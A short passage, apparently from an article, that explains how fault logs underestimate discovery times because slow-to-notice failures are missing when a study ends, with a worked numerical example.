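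All this comes from one system, and the discovery times are biased downwards because the study couldn't include failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended. Suppose two faults appear in a new system every day, one that takes three days to notice and one that takes 200. After eight weeks, the log contains more than 50 faults, with an average discovery time of three days. The true average is over 100 days, and nobody has noticed any of the 56 slower faults yet.
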